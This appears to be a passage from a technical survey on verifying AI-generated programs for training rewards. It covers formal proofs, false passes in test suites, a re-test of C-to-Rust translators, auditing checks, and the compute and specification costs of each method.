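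When the solver reaches no verdict, it seems better to use another check. *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024) rewrites loops to process several numbers at once. Each rewritten program must first pass ordinary tests. Alive2 then looks for differences that the tests missed, and it found some. If Alive2 reaches no verdict, the system moves on to further checks. A reward could follow the same order, with full credit for a proof, somewhat less for passing many random tests without one, and none for a counterexample. A program that stalls the solver would then earn no more than an ordinary correct one, although a wrong program that passes the tests would still earn the smaller reward.

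During repair, a timeout can also serve as feedback. *VecTrans* (2025) asks the model to revise its code after a timeout or a tool error, just as it does after a mismatch. This pushes the model towards code that the checker can handle, but only for the program being repaired.

Letting a model guess the missing verdict is riskier. *Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) trains models to predict the result in cases that are difficult for a formal tool. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, T-LLM, which combines a bounded checker with a model as judge, wrongly accepts 33.8% of cases.

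### Proofs without a bound

Language models can now use formal proof to settle some cases that solvers cannot. Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, combines GPT-5.5 with Lean. One branch tries to prove that the new code refines the old, while a parallel branch looks for a counterexample. Ordinary software splits the proof into small steps and completes the routine ones, then the model fills in the rest. Lean checks the result, so an invalid proof cannot lead to a wrong verdict.

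For loops, Trivet uses induction instead of a limit on iterations. One example divides $n$ by $a$, rounds down to get $x$, and then counts how many times it can subtract $b$. The new version simply computes $\lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor$. If $q$ is the number of subtractions so far, the proof rests on the fact that

$$q + \lfloor x/b \rfloor = \lfloor n/(ab) \rfloor$$

before and after every pass. With $n = 100$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, $x$ starts at 33 and the left side is $0 + 8$. After one subtraction $x$ is 29 and the left side is $1 + 7$. When $x$ falls below $b$, the second term is zero, so $q$ is the answer. One pass preserves the equation, so it holds for any number of passes. Trivet can likewise prove a rewrite for all word widths at once.

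Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases, including 27 of 28 with loops. In the remaining case, the product $x \cdot n$ replaced a loop that adds $x$ to a total $n$ times. The two differ when $n$ is zero and $x$ comes from an earlier undefined operation, because the loop never uses $x$ but the product does. Among 30 valid rewrites with a fixed word width and no loop, Trivet proved all 30 and Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. Liao and colleagues had chosen half of the 30 because they are difficult for solvers. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite and Trivet typically took about eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first. Trivet does not yet handle memory or floating-point numbers, and it handles only loops of one simple form.

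Ye, Ghai and colleagues go further and have the model write the faster program and the proof together. They used GPT-5.6 Sol on 189 Lean functions from Verina and accepted a rewrite only with a proof that it equals the original on every valid input. The model improved 156 of them. In a function that finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, it replaced a search whose running time doubles with each added element with a table, making the function over 4,000 times faster. The median speedup was only 1.12 times.

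This shows that requiring a proof need not limit a strong model to conservative changes. The reference can stay simple while the model looks for a complicated replacement. But the work was not a training experiment, and such a reward would measure skill at proving as well as at programming. Results can also still be inconclusive, because a failed proof can mean either that the program is wrong or only that the model did not find the argument.

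The proof also covers only the Lean code. Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean before optimizing them. They proved 92 rewrites equal to the translated functions, but they could only test, not prove, that the translations matched the original code. Across the 40 programs they translated, the Lean versions passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

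## How many wrong programs still pass?

A check's pass rate doesn't show how many of the accepted programs are wrong. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for generated code, repaired the tests and descriptions of 135 tasks and regraded 1,890 stored programs. Of the programs that had passed, 83 now failed, and 87 that had failed now passed. The repairs changed 9% of the verdicts but the pass rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

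Finding wrong programs that passed requires evidence the original check didn't use. Researchers can run the accepted programs on an independent set of inputs, as EvalPlus and the KernelBench audits did, or test them against new properties, as X-PBT did. Either method gives a minimum count of wrong programs, because the new tests miss bugs too. Researchers can also plant bugs in correct programs and count how many the check catches. A proof that two programs are equivalent covers every input, but only if the prover actually compared those programs.

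### Programs that contest judges had accepted

Contest sites judge submissions with hidden tests, so their verdicts can provide an independent check on a public test suite. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used these verdicts in *HARDTESTGEN* to measure how many of the programs that pass a suite are correct. With the tests from TACO, a large training dataset, 61% of the passing programs from a 7-billion-parameter model were correct, compared with 88% for GPT-4o, a stronger model. Both figures are averages over four difficulty levels. On the hardest problems, only 18% of the small model's passing programs were correct. Tests from model-written generator programs raised the averages to 79% for the small model and 93% for GPT-4o.

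The hidden tests miss bugs too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 20,375 human submissions that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. Five coding agents wrote tests from the problem statement and one correct solution, without seeing the submissions or the official tests. The best single agent exposed 597 wrong submissions, and the five together exposed 906, or 4.4%. Each agent missed many that the others caught, so the true number is probably higher.

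Xie and colleagues took the expected outputs from eight accepted solutions and required a separate validator to approve each input. One agent's tests initially flagged 729 submissions as wrong. In 125 cases, a vote among a larger group of accepted solutions contradicted the expected output, and another 15 submissions differed only by rounding, which left 589. Across all five agents, the validators excluded another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on invalid inputs, more than the 906 that remained.

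### Choosing inputs after reading both programs

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, present ProbeGen, a system that searches for differences between a generated program and its reference:

1. A model, Gemini Flash 2.0, reads both programs and writes code that produces inputs on which they might disagree.
2. The harness checks the types of the inputs, runs both programs and compares the outputs.
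3. If the outputs match, the model sees them and tries again.
4. If they differ, a model judges from the task description whether the difference matters.

The harness runs both programs, so if the model misreads the code, it wastes an attempt but can't create a false difference. The search takes up to 21 model calls per program. Allamanis and Yin found that letting the model learn from earlier attempts was generally a better use of those calls than drawing more independent samples.

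About 10,000 programs were collected for LBPP, a set of Python tasks. ProbeGen flagged 24.3% of those that passed the unit tests as differing from the reference in a way that mattered. Human reviewers agreed with 77.1% of a sample of these flags, which lowers the estimate to 18.7%. Without its fourth step, ProbeGen would have flagged about 43%.

Some differences in output are hard even for people to judge. One task is to count how many times a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. Python converts the Greek letters "ΣΣ" to "σς" when it lower-cases them together, but to "σσ" when it lower-cases them one at a time. Two reasonable programs can therefore give different counts.

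The prompts asked for varied mistakes by casting the model as, for example, a "careless" or "novice" programmer, so the 18.7% is not a typical error rate. ProbeGen also missed some wrong programs, as the unit tests rejected about one in seven of the programs for which it had found no difference. Random testing with Hypothesis worked poorly on these tasks. It could run on only about 60% of the programs, and it reported many differences on invalid inputs because it had only type annotations to guide it.

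### Re-testing eleven C-to-Rust translators

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Muhammad Hassnain, November 2026) surveys 34 systems that translate C to Rust with a language model and have published success rates from an automatic check. In 25 of them, the model revises its translation after the system has run it on some inputs. Only six of those 25 have published results on inputs that were not used for the revisions. Only one of the 34 has published a test of its check on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain re-tested all eleven systems whose C and Rust had both been released in a form that others could run.

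Nearly all the inputs came from fixed scripts. Functions received values such as the ends of each argument's range and powers of two plus or minus one, while programs received combinations of command-line options and various files. The harness compared every visible output, including return values, exit codes and written files.

A difference counted only if the C had no undefined behaviour on that input. To check this, Hassnain ran the C with the sanitizers of two compilers and required identical results at three optimization levels and with two ways of representing characters. Differences on inputs that broke a documented precondition did not count either. Hassnain then traced each remaining difference to the Rust code and counted differences with the same cause as one defect.

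All eleven systems had released defective translations. The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these, 93 were outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 others, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output instead of the C code, so a user might prefer it. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations, including 56 with an outright error.

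| System | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by its own check | Planted bugs the re-test caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 | At least 78% in integer functions, 60% in others |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 | Not given |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 | 88% in integer functions |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
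| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 | 53% |

Syzygy, PtrTrans and RustAssure had one defective translation each, with no recorded verdict. (ACTOR is a different system from Li and colleagues' ACToR.)

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. Even a formal tool can miss a defect this way. One of VERT's translations should compute $n(2n-1)$, but the Rust program sums a series that equals $n^2$, so for $n = 3$ it returns 9 instead of 15. VERT's bounded checker ran the Rust program on the fixed value 12, then ran a copy of the C program on an unknown value limited to 0 or 1. The analysis never reached the assertion that the results were equal, so it found no violation and reported a pass. VERT recorded 90 passes from this checker, and none had reached the assertion. Even a working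 comparison on 0 and 1 would have missed this bug, because the formulas agree on both values.

VERT also uses a fuzzer, but the released command only replays saved inputs, which just two of its 506 benchmark programs have. The records don't show whether the developers originally ran the fuzzer some other way.

Syzygy's random tests missed a bug in its translation of the compression program Zopfli. When the input is empty, the original C program writes a final block, but the translation writes nothing. Syzygy's paper reports that the translation passed a million random inputs, but each had between 10 and 10 million characters. The generator could never produce an empty input, so the bug's failure rate in these tests was zero.

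In three other cases, the check ran an input that exposed the error but compared only part of the result. In one, RustMap's version of the compression program bzip2 starts every compressed file with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary bzip2 refuses to decompress it. RustMap's check missed this because it first passed the file through a recovery tool, which repaired it. In another, a test program in SACTOR printed that it had failed but ended with the exit code for success, and the check read only the exit code.

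FLOURINE's fuzzer had correctly rejected all six defective translations, but the release contained these rejected first drafts instead of the versions that passed. One function should pack four bytes into a 32-bit number, but the Rust translation adds them, so 24, 211, 56 and 46 give 337 instead of 775,475,992. ACTOR's check also worked on the inputs it used. When Hassnain replayed those recorded inputs, they exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected.

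The 160 defects are a minimum. To measure how many bugs the re-test's harnesses catch, Hassnain planted bugs in translations that agreed with the C, for example by swapping an operator or changing a constant by one. The harnesses caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. The lowest rate was for C2SaferRust, even though its four utilities received 8,574 test cases. About two thirds of the missed bugs that could have affected the output were in code that none of the inputs reached. Dividing the number of defects by the catch rate would not give a reliable total, because translation errors may be easier or harder to expose than planted ones.

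### Does catching more wrong programs train a better model?

A check can catch many more wrong programs without producing a much better model. In the following comparisons, researchers trained a model with weaker or stronger tests and then measured it on separate problems:

| Tests compared | Difference in the tests | Difference in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| TACO or HARDTESTGEN | Correct share of a 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs: 61% or 79% | 37.0% or 39.4% on LiveCodeBench |
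| CodeContests or CodeContests+ | Nearly twice as many problems with reliable tests | 78.6% or 81.2% on medium LiveCodeBench problems, 32.9% or 34.0% on hard ones |
| Existing tests or Themis | Wrong solutions caught: 89.3% or 94.7% | 18.7% or 20.1% on LiveCodeBench |
| MBPP or its additional tests | 15.3% of solutions that passed the first failed the second | 0.20 points better with the additional tests |

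The HARDTESTGEN experiment is the only one in the table in which training with the weaker tests appeared to make the model worse. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 38.5% of the problems before training and 37.0% after training with the TACO tests. But the evaluation used only 105 problems, so the 2.5-point gap between this model and the one trained with the HARDTESTGEN tests is fewer than three problems. The gap was larger when each model had ten attempts per problem, with 57.1% solved after training with the TACO tests and 64.8% after training with the HARDTESTGEN tests.

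*Klear-CodeTest* also reports better results on medium and hard problems from training with 16 generated tests per problem than with 16 original ones. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored between 65.3% and 66.2% on LiveCodeBench with four earlier kinds of generated tests. Using a varied selection of model-written tests that exposed nearly correct programs raised the score from 65.4% to 67.8%. The full method reached 68.4%, but the last 0.6 points came from changing the reward to give partial credit.

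Zhang's MBPP experiment shows why the training reward is a poor measure of progress. The model trained on the original tests received a reward 8.4 points higher than the one trained on the additional tests, yet did no better on new tasks. Zhang estimates with 95% confidence that training on the original tests lowered the model's score on those tasks by less than 0.75 points. The share of false passes showed no growth in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a small rise could easily have gone undetected in one of these experiments.

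Experiments with random errors don't settle how much harm weak tests do. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) randomly flipped test results during training, and according to Zhang, error rates of up to 15% did little damage. But its controlled experiments did not include the repeatable errors that weak tests make.

All of these comparisons of test suites used stored tests generated in advance. The results show the benefit of better stored tests, but not whether drawing new inputs during training, or checking properties instead of stored answers, would help more.

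### Auditing a check

The failures in the re-test suggest an audit that a training team could run on any check:

1. **Run correct programs.** Use several that work in different ways. Any rejection is a false fail, unless the program turns out to be wrong.
2. **Confirm that the comparison happens.** Plant a bug that changes the output on every input. If the program still passes, the check may never reach its assertion, as happened with VERT.
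3. **Plant subtler bugs and measure the catch rate.** Leave out changes that don't affect the program's behaviour.
4. **Hold out some inputs.** Write a second generator, keep its inputs out of training and repair, and run the accepted programs on them. Include cases the first generator cannot produce, such as the empty input.

Removing part of the correct fix is one way to plant a realistic bug in tasks that ask a model to fix existing software. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark, the reference fix still received full marks with one block of changes missing. To check their auditing system, the researchers also tested it on a grader written to be correct and on one with a planted defect.

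The catch rate can be combined with the pass rate to estimate how many accepted programs are wrong. Suppose a check accepts every correct program and misses a fraction $m$ of wrong ones. If a fraction $P$ of all rollouts pass, the correct fraction is

$$c = \frac{P - m}{1 - m}.$$

If 52% of rollouts pass and the check caught 80 of 100 planted bugs, then the miss rate is $m = 0.2$ and the share of rollouts that are correct is $c = 0.4$. The remaining 12% of rollouts are false passes, which make up 23% of the accepted programs. With only 100 planted bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong could be from 14% to 38%. The estimate also assumes that the check catches the model's own mistakes as often as planted ones. Even a perfect catch rate would not rule out false passes, because it applies only to the cases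 in the test, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out.

Wrong programs written by the model are a useful addition to planted bugs when checking tests. Before training, Zhang flagged the MBPP tasks in which at least one of 16 sampled solutions was a false pass, meaning a wrong program that passed the tests. During training, false passes made up 46% of the rewarded programs on the flagged tasks and 2% on the others. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of all false passes.

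The audit needs repeating during training, because the model's programs change. Gupta and Joshi describe a check that uses no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the checker accepted answers close to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. On MBPP, programs written during training exposed weak tests in 74 tasks that Zhang's first audit had marked as clean. The audit had missed them mostly because it sampled too few passing solutions.

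## What do these checks cost in compute and specification effort?

Running generated programs on random inputs usually takes much less time than generating the programs. Fuzzers and solvers can take far longer, and so can specifying correct behaviour by hand.

### A budget for one training step

Suppose a training step produces $R$ rollouts. The harness runs each on $n$ inputs at $t$ seconds per input and spreads the work over $c$ processor cores. Checking then takes

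$$T = \frac{R\,n\,t}{c}$$

seconds. With 128 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, there are 2,048 programs. Running each on 1,000 inputs of 2 milliseconds takes 4,096 core-seconds, or 64 seconds on 64 cores.

This leaves out the time to start each program. If the harness started a new process for every input and each start took 20 milliseconds, checking would take almost 12 minutes per step instead of one. The harness in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* therefore compiles each program once and then runs all its inputs. But reusing one process lets a program carry data over from one input to the next, which may change its later answers.

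A harness can also stop at the first failure. A program with failure rate $f$ then needs about $1/f$ inputs on average, or exactly

$$\frac{1-(1-f)^n}{f}$$

if the harness gives up after $n$. With a limit of 1,000, that is 2 inputs for $f = 0.5$, 100 for $f = 0.01$ and 632 for $f = 0.001$. Correct programs always need all 1,000.

In the earlier example, 30% of rollouts are correct, 35% have a failure rate of 0.5 and 35% have a failure rate of 0.001. Stopping early cuts the average to 522 inputs per program, so the step takes 33 seconds instead of 64. About 82% of the remaining runs are on programs that pass. The saving shrinks as the model improves, because more of its programs use the full budget.

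Early stopping saves the most time on programs that never finish. If 5% of the rollouts loop forever and the time limit is 10 seconds per input, stopping each one at its first timeout takes 16 seconds on 64 cores, while trying all 1,000 inputs would take more than four hours. Early stopping never changes an all-or-nothing reward, but it doesn't work when the reward is the share of inputs passed, because that requires running them all.

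### Checking time in reported training runs

CodeV-R1's circuit checker processes 15 programs per second with 32 parallel processes, so each program takes one process about 2.1 seconds, for up to 200,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning in 127 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 25 minutes per step. They generated 2,048 programs per step, which the checker could process in about 137 seconds. That would be roughly 9% of the step if nothing else ran during checking.

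The true number of checks was higher because the harness also has to check programs that are later discarded. The training method discards every prompt whose rollouts all pass or all fail, then generates more to fill the batch. Zhu and colleagues made the run 1.25 times faster by predicting how many prompts they would discard and generating enough at once. The whole project used about 2,656 GPU-hours, including 624 for distillation.

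Other runs show similar proportions. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed reinforcement learning on coding tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model. Generating the programs took 66% of each step, checking them 13% and updating the model 21%. For mathematics, where the harness only compares answers, checking took 5%.

Computing the reward can take an even smaller share of the time when a rollout is a long series of actions in a software project. In *Dockerless* (2026), such rollouts took 2,308 seconds on average, while computing the reward took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the method. The slowest method, in which a model explores the project instead of running tests, took 7.2% of the combined rollout and reward time.

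Formal verification need not slow training either. Ma and colleagues allowed 30 seconds for each attempt in Dafny and 90 in Nagini, a verifier for Python. A training step with their 35-billion-parameter model took about an hour on the Dafny tasks. Updating the model took just over half of that time and generation about a third. The verifier ran while the model was generating, so lowering the verifier's time limit did not shorten the step.

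### When checking becomes the bottleneck

If the harness checks each program as soon as the model finishes it, checking delays training only when it takes longer than generation. If generation takes ten minutes in the example with 2,048 rollouts and 64 cores, the harness could run about 9,400 inputs per program at 2 milliseconds each. If each input took half a second, as large contest inputs might, it could run only 37 per program.

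Fuzzers and solvers easily exceed the ten-minute budget set by generation. At Meta's ten minutes of fuzzing per patch, checking 2,048 rollouts would take over five hours on 64 cores, and finishing within the budget would require 2,048 cores. A 30-second solver run on each program would take 16 minutes on 64 cores.

Faster generation also increases the share of training time spent on checking. Gao and colleagues made training 1.48 times faster, mainly by grouping the prompts that lead to very long answers. If checking took as long as before, its share would rise from 13% to about 19%. They therefore run checks while generation continues and adjust the time limits for running code.

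*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that setting up the environment and checking the result take little time on average but occasionally cause long delays. If every rollout has to finish before the update, one stuck check holds up the whole batch. LEGO-RL sets a separate time limit for each stage and lets the other rollouts continue.

Time limits in training are short. Wang and colleagues allowed 10 seconds when they trained Code-A1's programmer and tester. In their experiments with partial credit, Li and colleagues allowed three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. A short limit can reject a correct but slow program, especially on a busy machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* found that running checks on the same machines as the model distorted the results as well as the measured times.

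The harness also has to distinguish a slow program from a failure of the harness itself. Wang and colleagues retry a failed execution up to five times. If the service still doesn't respond, they give the whole group a reward of zero, so that all advantages are zero and the fault doesn't affect the model.

### Ways to save, and the errors they allow

The simplest way to save compute is to run quick checks first. *AutoVecCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that processes several numbers at once. It first checks whether each program matches the original, with a limit of 20 seconds. Only programs that pass are timed, which can take up to 150 seconds. Each task gets its own processor core because other work on the same core would disturb the timing.

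The same order works for solvers, with random inputs run first. In the earlier mix of rollouts, about 43% pass 1,000 random inputs. Running the 30-second solver only on those takes 7 minutes, instead of 16 for all of them. This adds no false passes as long as every rewarded program has to pass both stages. If the harness skips the solver when time runs out, it accepts any incorrect program that passed the random inputs.

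A team might instead run the slower check on a random 10% of the programs that pass the faster one. This gives a good estimate of how many are wrong, but does little to train the model not to write them. A wrong program that passes the faster check would still earn an average reward of 0.9, even if the slower check caught it every time it ran.

In differential testing, the harness can store the reference program's outputs. If all 16 rollouts for a prompt share the same inputs, the reference runs once per prompt instead of once per rollout. In the example, this cuts the reference's share of the work from 64 seconds to 4 if it is as fast as the generated programs. Reusing the stored outputs in later steps saves a little more, but it turns the random tests into a fixed list, which allows false passes. Errors in the reference also remain in the stored outputs until someone recomputes those outputs.

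Ma and colleagues store the verifier's result and reuse it when a model submits an identical program again in the same step. This causes no new errors because a proof stays valid. If the check used random inputs instead, reusing the result would let a program with a rare fault pass again after it had passed once by luck, when fresh inputs might have caught the fault.

Running fewer tests saves time on every passing program, and Themis's detection rate fell by less than one percentage point when only a fifth of its tests were kept. But researchers choose which tests to keep by running them on known wrong programs. A test that catches none of these looks redundant, even if no other test would catch a mistake the model starts making later. When the number of random inputs is cut instead, the loss in detection is easier to predict, because the failure-rate formula gives the chance of missing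 each fault.

### Who writes the specification?

Besides computing time, these checks require someone to write an input generator, state the preconditions, choose properties or find a reference program, and decide which differences in output matter. This takes a few lines for sorting integers, but for complicated inputs the generator alone can be a large program. *Beginner's Luck* (2016) cites two handwritten Haskell generators, one for machine states and one for well-typed programs in a small language, each over 1,500 lines long.

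Writing specifications takes much less effort when one specification covers many tasks. CodeV-R1's checker adapts to each reference circuit, so nobody has to write a generator for every task. Each contest problem, however, has its own constraints and needs a separate generator and validator.

There is little direct evidence on how long it takes to write specifications. The available studies describe which parts developers find hard, but they don't measure hours. If a person needed 30 minutes per task, 10,000 tasks would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

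*Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports on 30 interviews with developers at Jane Street, a financial firm that uses property-based testing heavily. In 16 of them, developers said writing specifications slowed them down. Some didn't know which properties to test, and others could recognise a correct output but struggled to express the rule in code. Seven called writing generators high-effort and six called it tedious. Most of these developers were experienced and liked the method, so beginners probably find it harder.

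The developers interviewed used property-based testing mainly where it was easy. Their most common choice, mentioned in 17 interviews, was to compare the code with a reference implementation. A training team can do the same by selecting tasks that already have a reference implementation, but the model then gets less practice on other tasks.

The developers also kept these tests fast enough to run after every edit, with time limits from 50 milliseconds to 30 seconds. They let fuzzers run separately for hours or days, and one developer forgot about a fuzzer on a spare server for a year and a half.

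Python developers seem to have similar difficulties. *Property-based testing in Python* (de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2026) examined 367 tests from open-source projects and 213 questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The median test had only 14 lines, and the median among tests that compared the code with a trusted implementation was 21. These counts probably understate the work, because 17% of the tests used generators defined elsewhere in the same project.

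Generating data was the most common subject of the forum questions, at 37%. One developer needed matrices in which no column was a combination of the others. Generating random matrices and discarding the unsuitable ones worked but took too much computation. Another developer's generated tables often had columns containing only missing values.

Some developers save time by trying fewer inputs per test. Hypothesis tries 100 by default, but among tests that set their own number, the most common choice was 10.

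It is also hard to tell whether a generator is good enough. In 11 of Goldstein and colleagues' interviews, developers said they did not think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. One developer had published buggy code because the generator never produced the case they had in mind.

*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) offers a more rigorous approach with Basalt, a library that lets developers prove facts about a generator's output, such as a minimum probability for a certain feature. If a developer proved that at least a tenth of the generated lists contain a repeated element, 29 independent lists would expose the faulty quicksort with at least 95% probability. But the developer still has to know that repeated elements matter.

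### From writing to reviewing

Before language models, tools could automate only a small part of this work. Hypothesis includes Ghostwriter, which fills in templates for common kinds of property. De Oliveira and colleagues compared these templates with 203 real tests of the kinds it supports, and judged that Ghostwriter could have produced 18% in full and 30% in part. Some templates also leave a placeholder for the generator, which the developer has to supply.

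A language model can write the whole test at modest cost. Jing and colleagues spent $2,288 on model access for the 4,800 main runs of PBT-Bench, or about 48 cents per run. The runs also took about 200 hours on a 96-core machine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost more than average, at about $2.10 per problem when asked for property tests, roughly twice as much as with the open-ended prompt.

Finding bugs in real packages cost more. The agent built by Maaz and colleagues used 2.21 billion tokens and cost $5,474 to run, or $5.56 per bug report. Since 56% of the reports they reviewed were valid, they estimated a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. These are 2025 prices for Claude Opus 4.1.

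The $9.93 doesn't include the reviewers' time. If a developer who costs $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each report, review would add about $27 per valid bug, nearly three times the cost of the model. Review would probably also cost more than the model for a training set. At $2.10 per task, property tests for 10,000 tasks would cost $21,000, and reviewing each for only five minutes would take more than 800 hours.

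Reviewing a property may be easier than reviewing a long list of examples. In 18 of the Jane Street interviews, developers valued property-based tests in code review because the tests describe compactly what a program does. Gaps in a generator are harder to see, because a line that discards the inputs that trigger a bug, as in many of the failed PBT-Bench tests, looks like an ordinary precondition.

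The audit described earlier, which uses correct programs and planted bugs, can automate part of the review. It can't determine what an ambiguous task requires, so people's time is probably best spent on cases where the task description and the reference program disagree.

### The methods compared

The computing times below are rough figures for one short generated program that takes 2 milliseconds per input, except where noted in the table.

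| Method | Compute per program | Specification work | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | 0.04 seconds for 20 tests | Inputs and correct answers for every task | Any case missing from the list |
| Property-based testing | 2 seconds for 1,000 inputs, plus the property checks | Generator, preconditions and properties | Wrong outputs that satisfy every property, and inputs the generator rarely produces |
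| Differential testing | 2 seconds for 1,000 inputs, plus running the reference; also about 2 seconds per circuit in CodeV-R1 | Generator, preconditions and comparison rule, if a reference exists | Mistakes shared with the reference, and inputs the generator rarely produces |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Often minutes, and hours or days outside training | A harness, and little else if only crashes count | Wrong answers that don't cause a crash |
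| Symbolic execution | Seconds for a short function, hours for a library | An oracle, and models of files and other outside input | Paths the tool doesn't finish exploring |
| Bounded equivalence checking | Under a second to hours, sometimes without a verdict | A reference, preconditions and limits on size or loops | Faults that appear only beyond the limits |
| Program verification | Up to 30 or 90 seconds per attempt in Ma and colleagues' runs, plus the model's work on the proof | A formal specification | Requirements missing from the specification |
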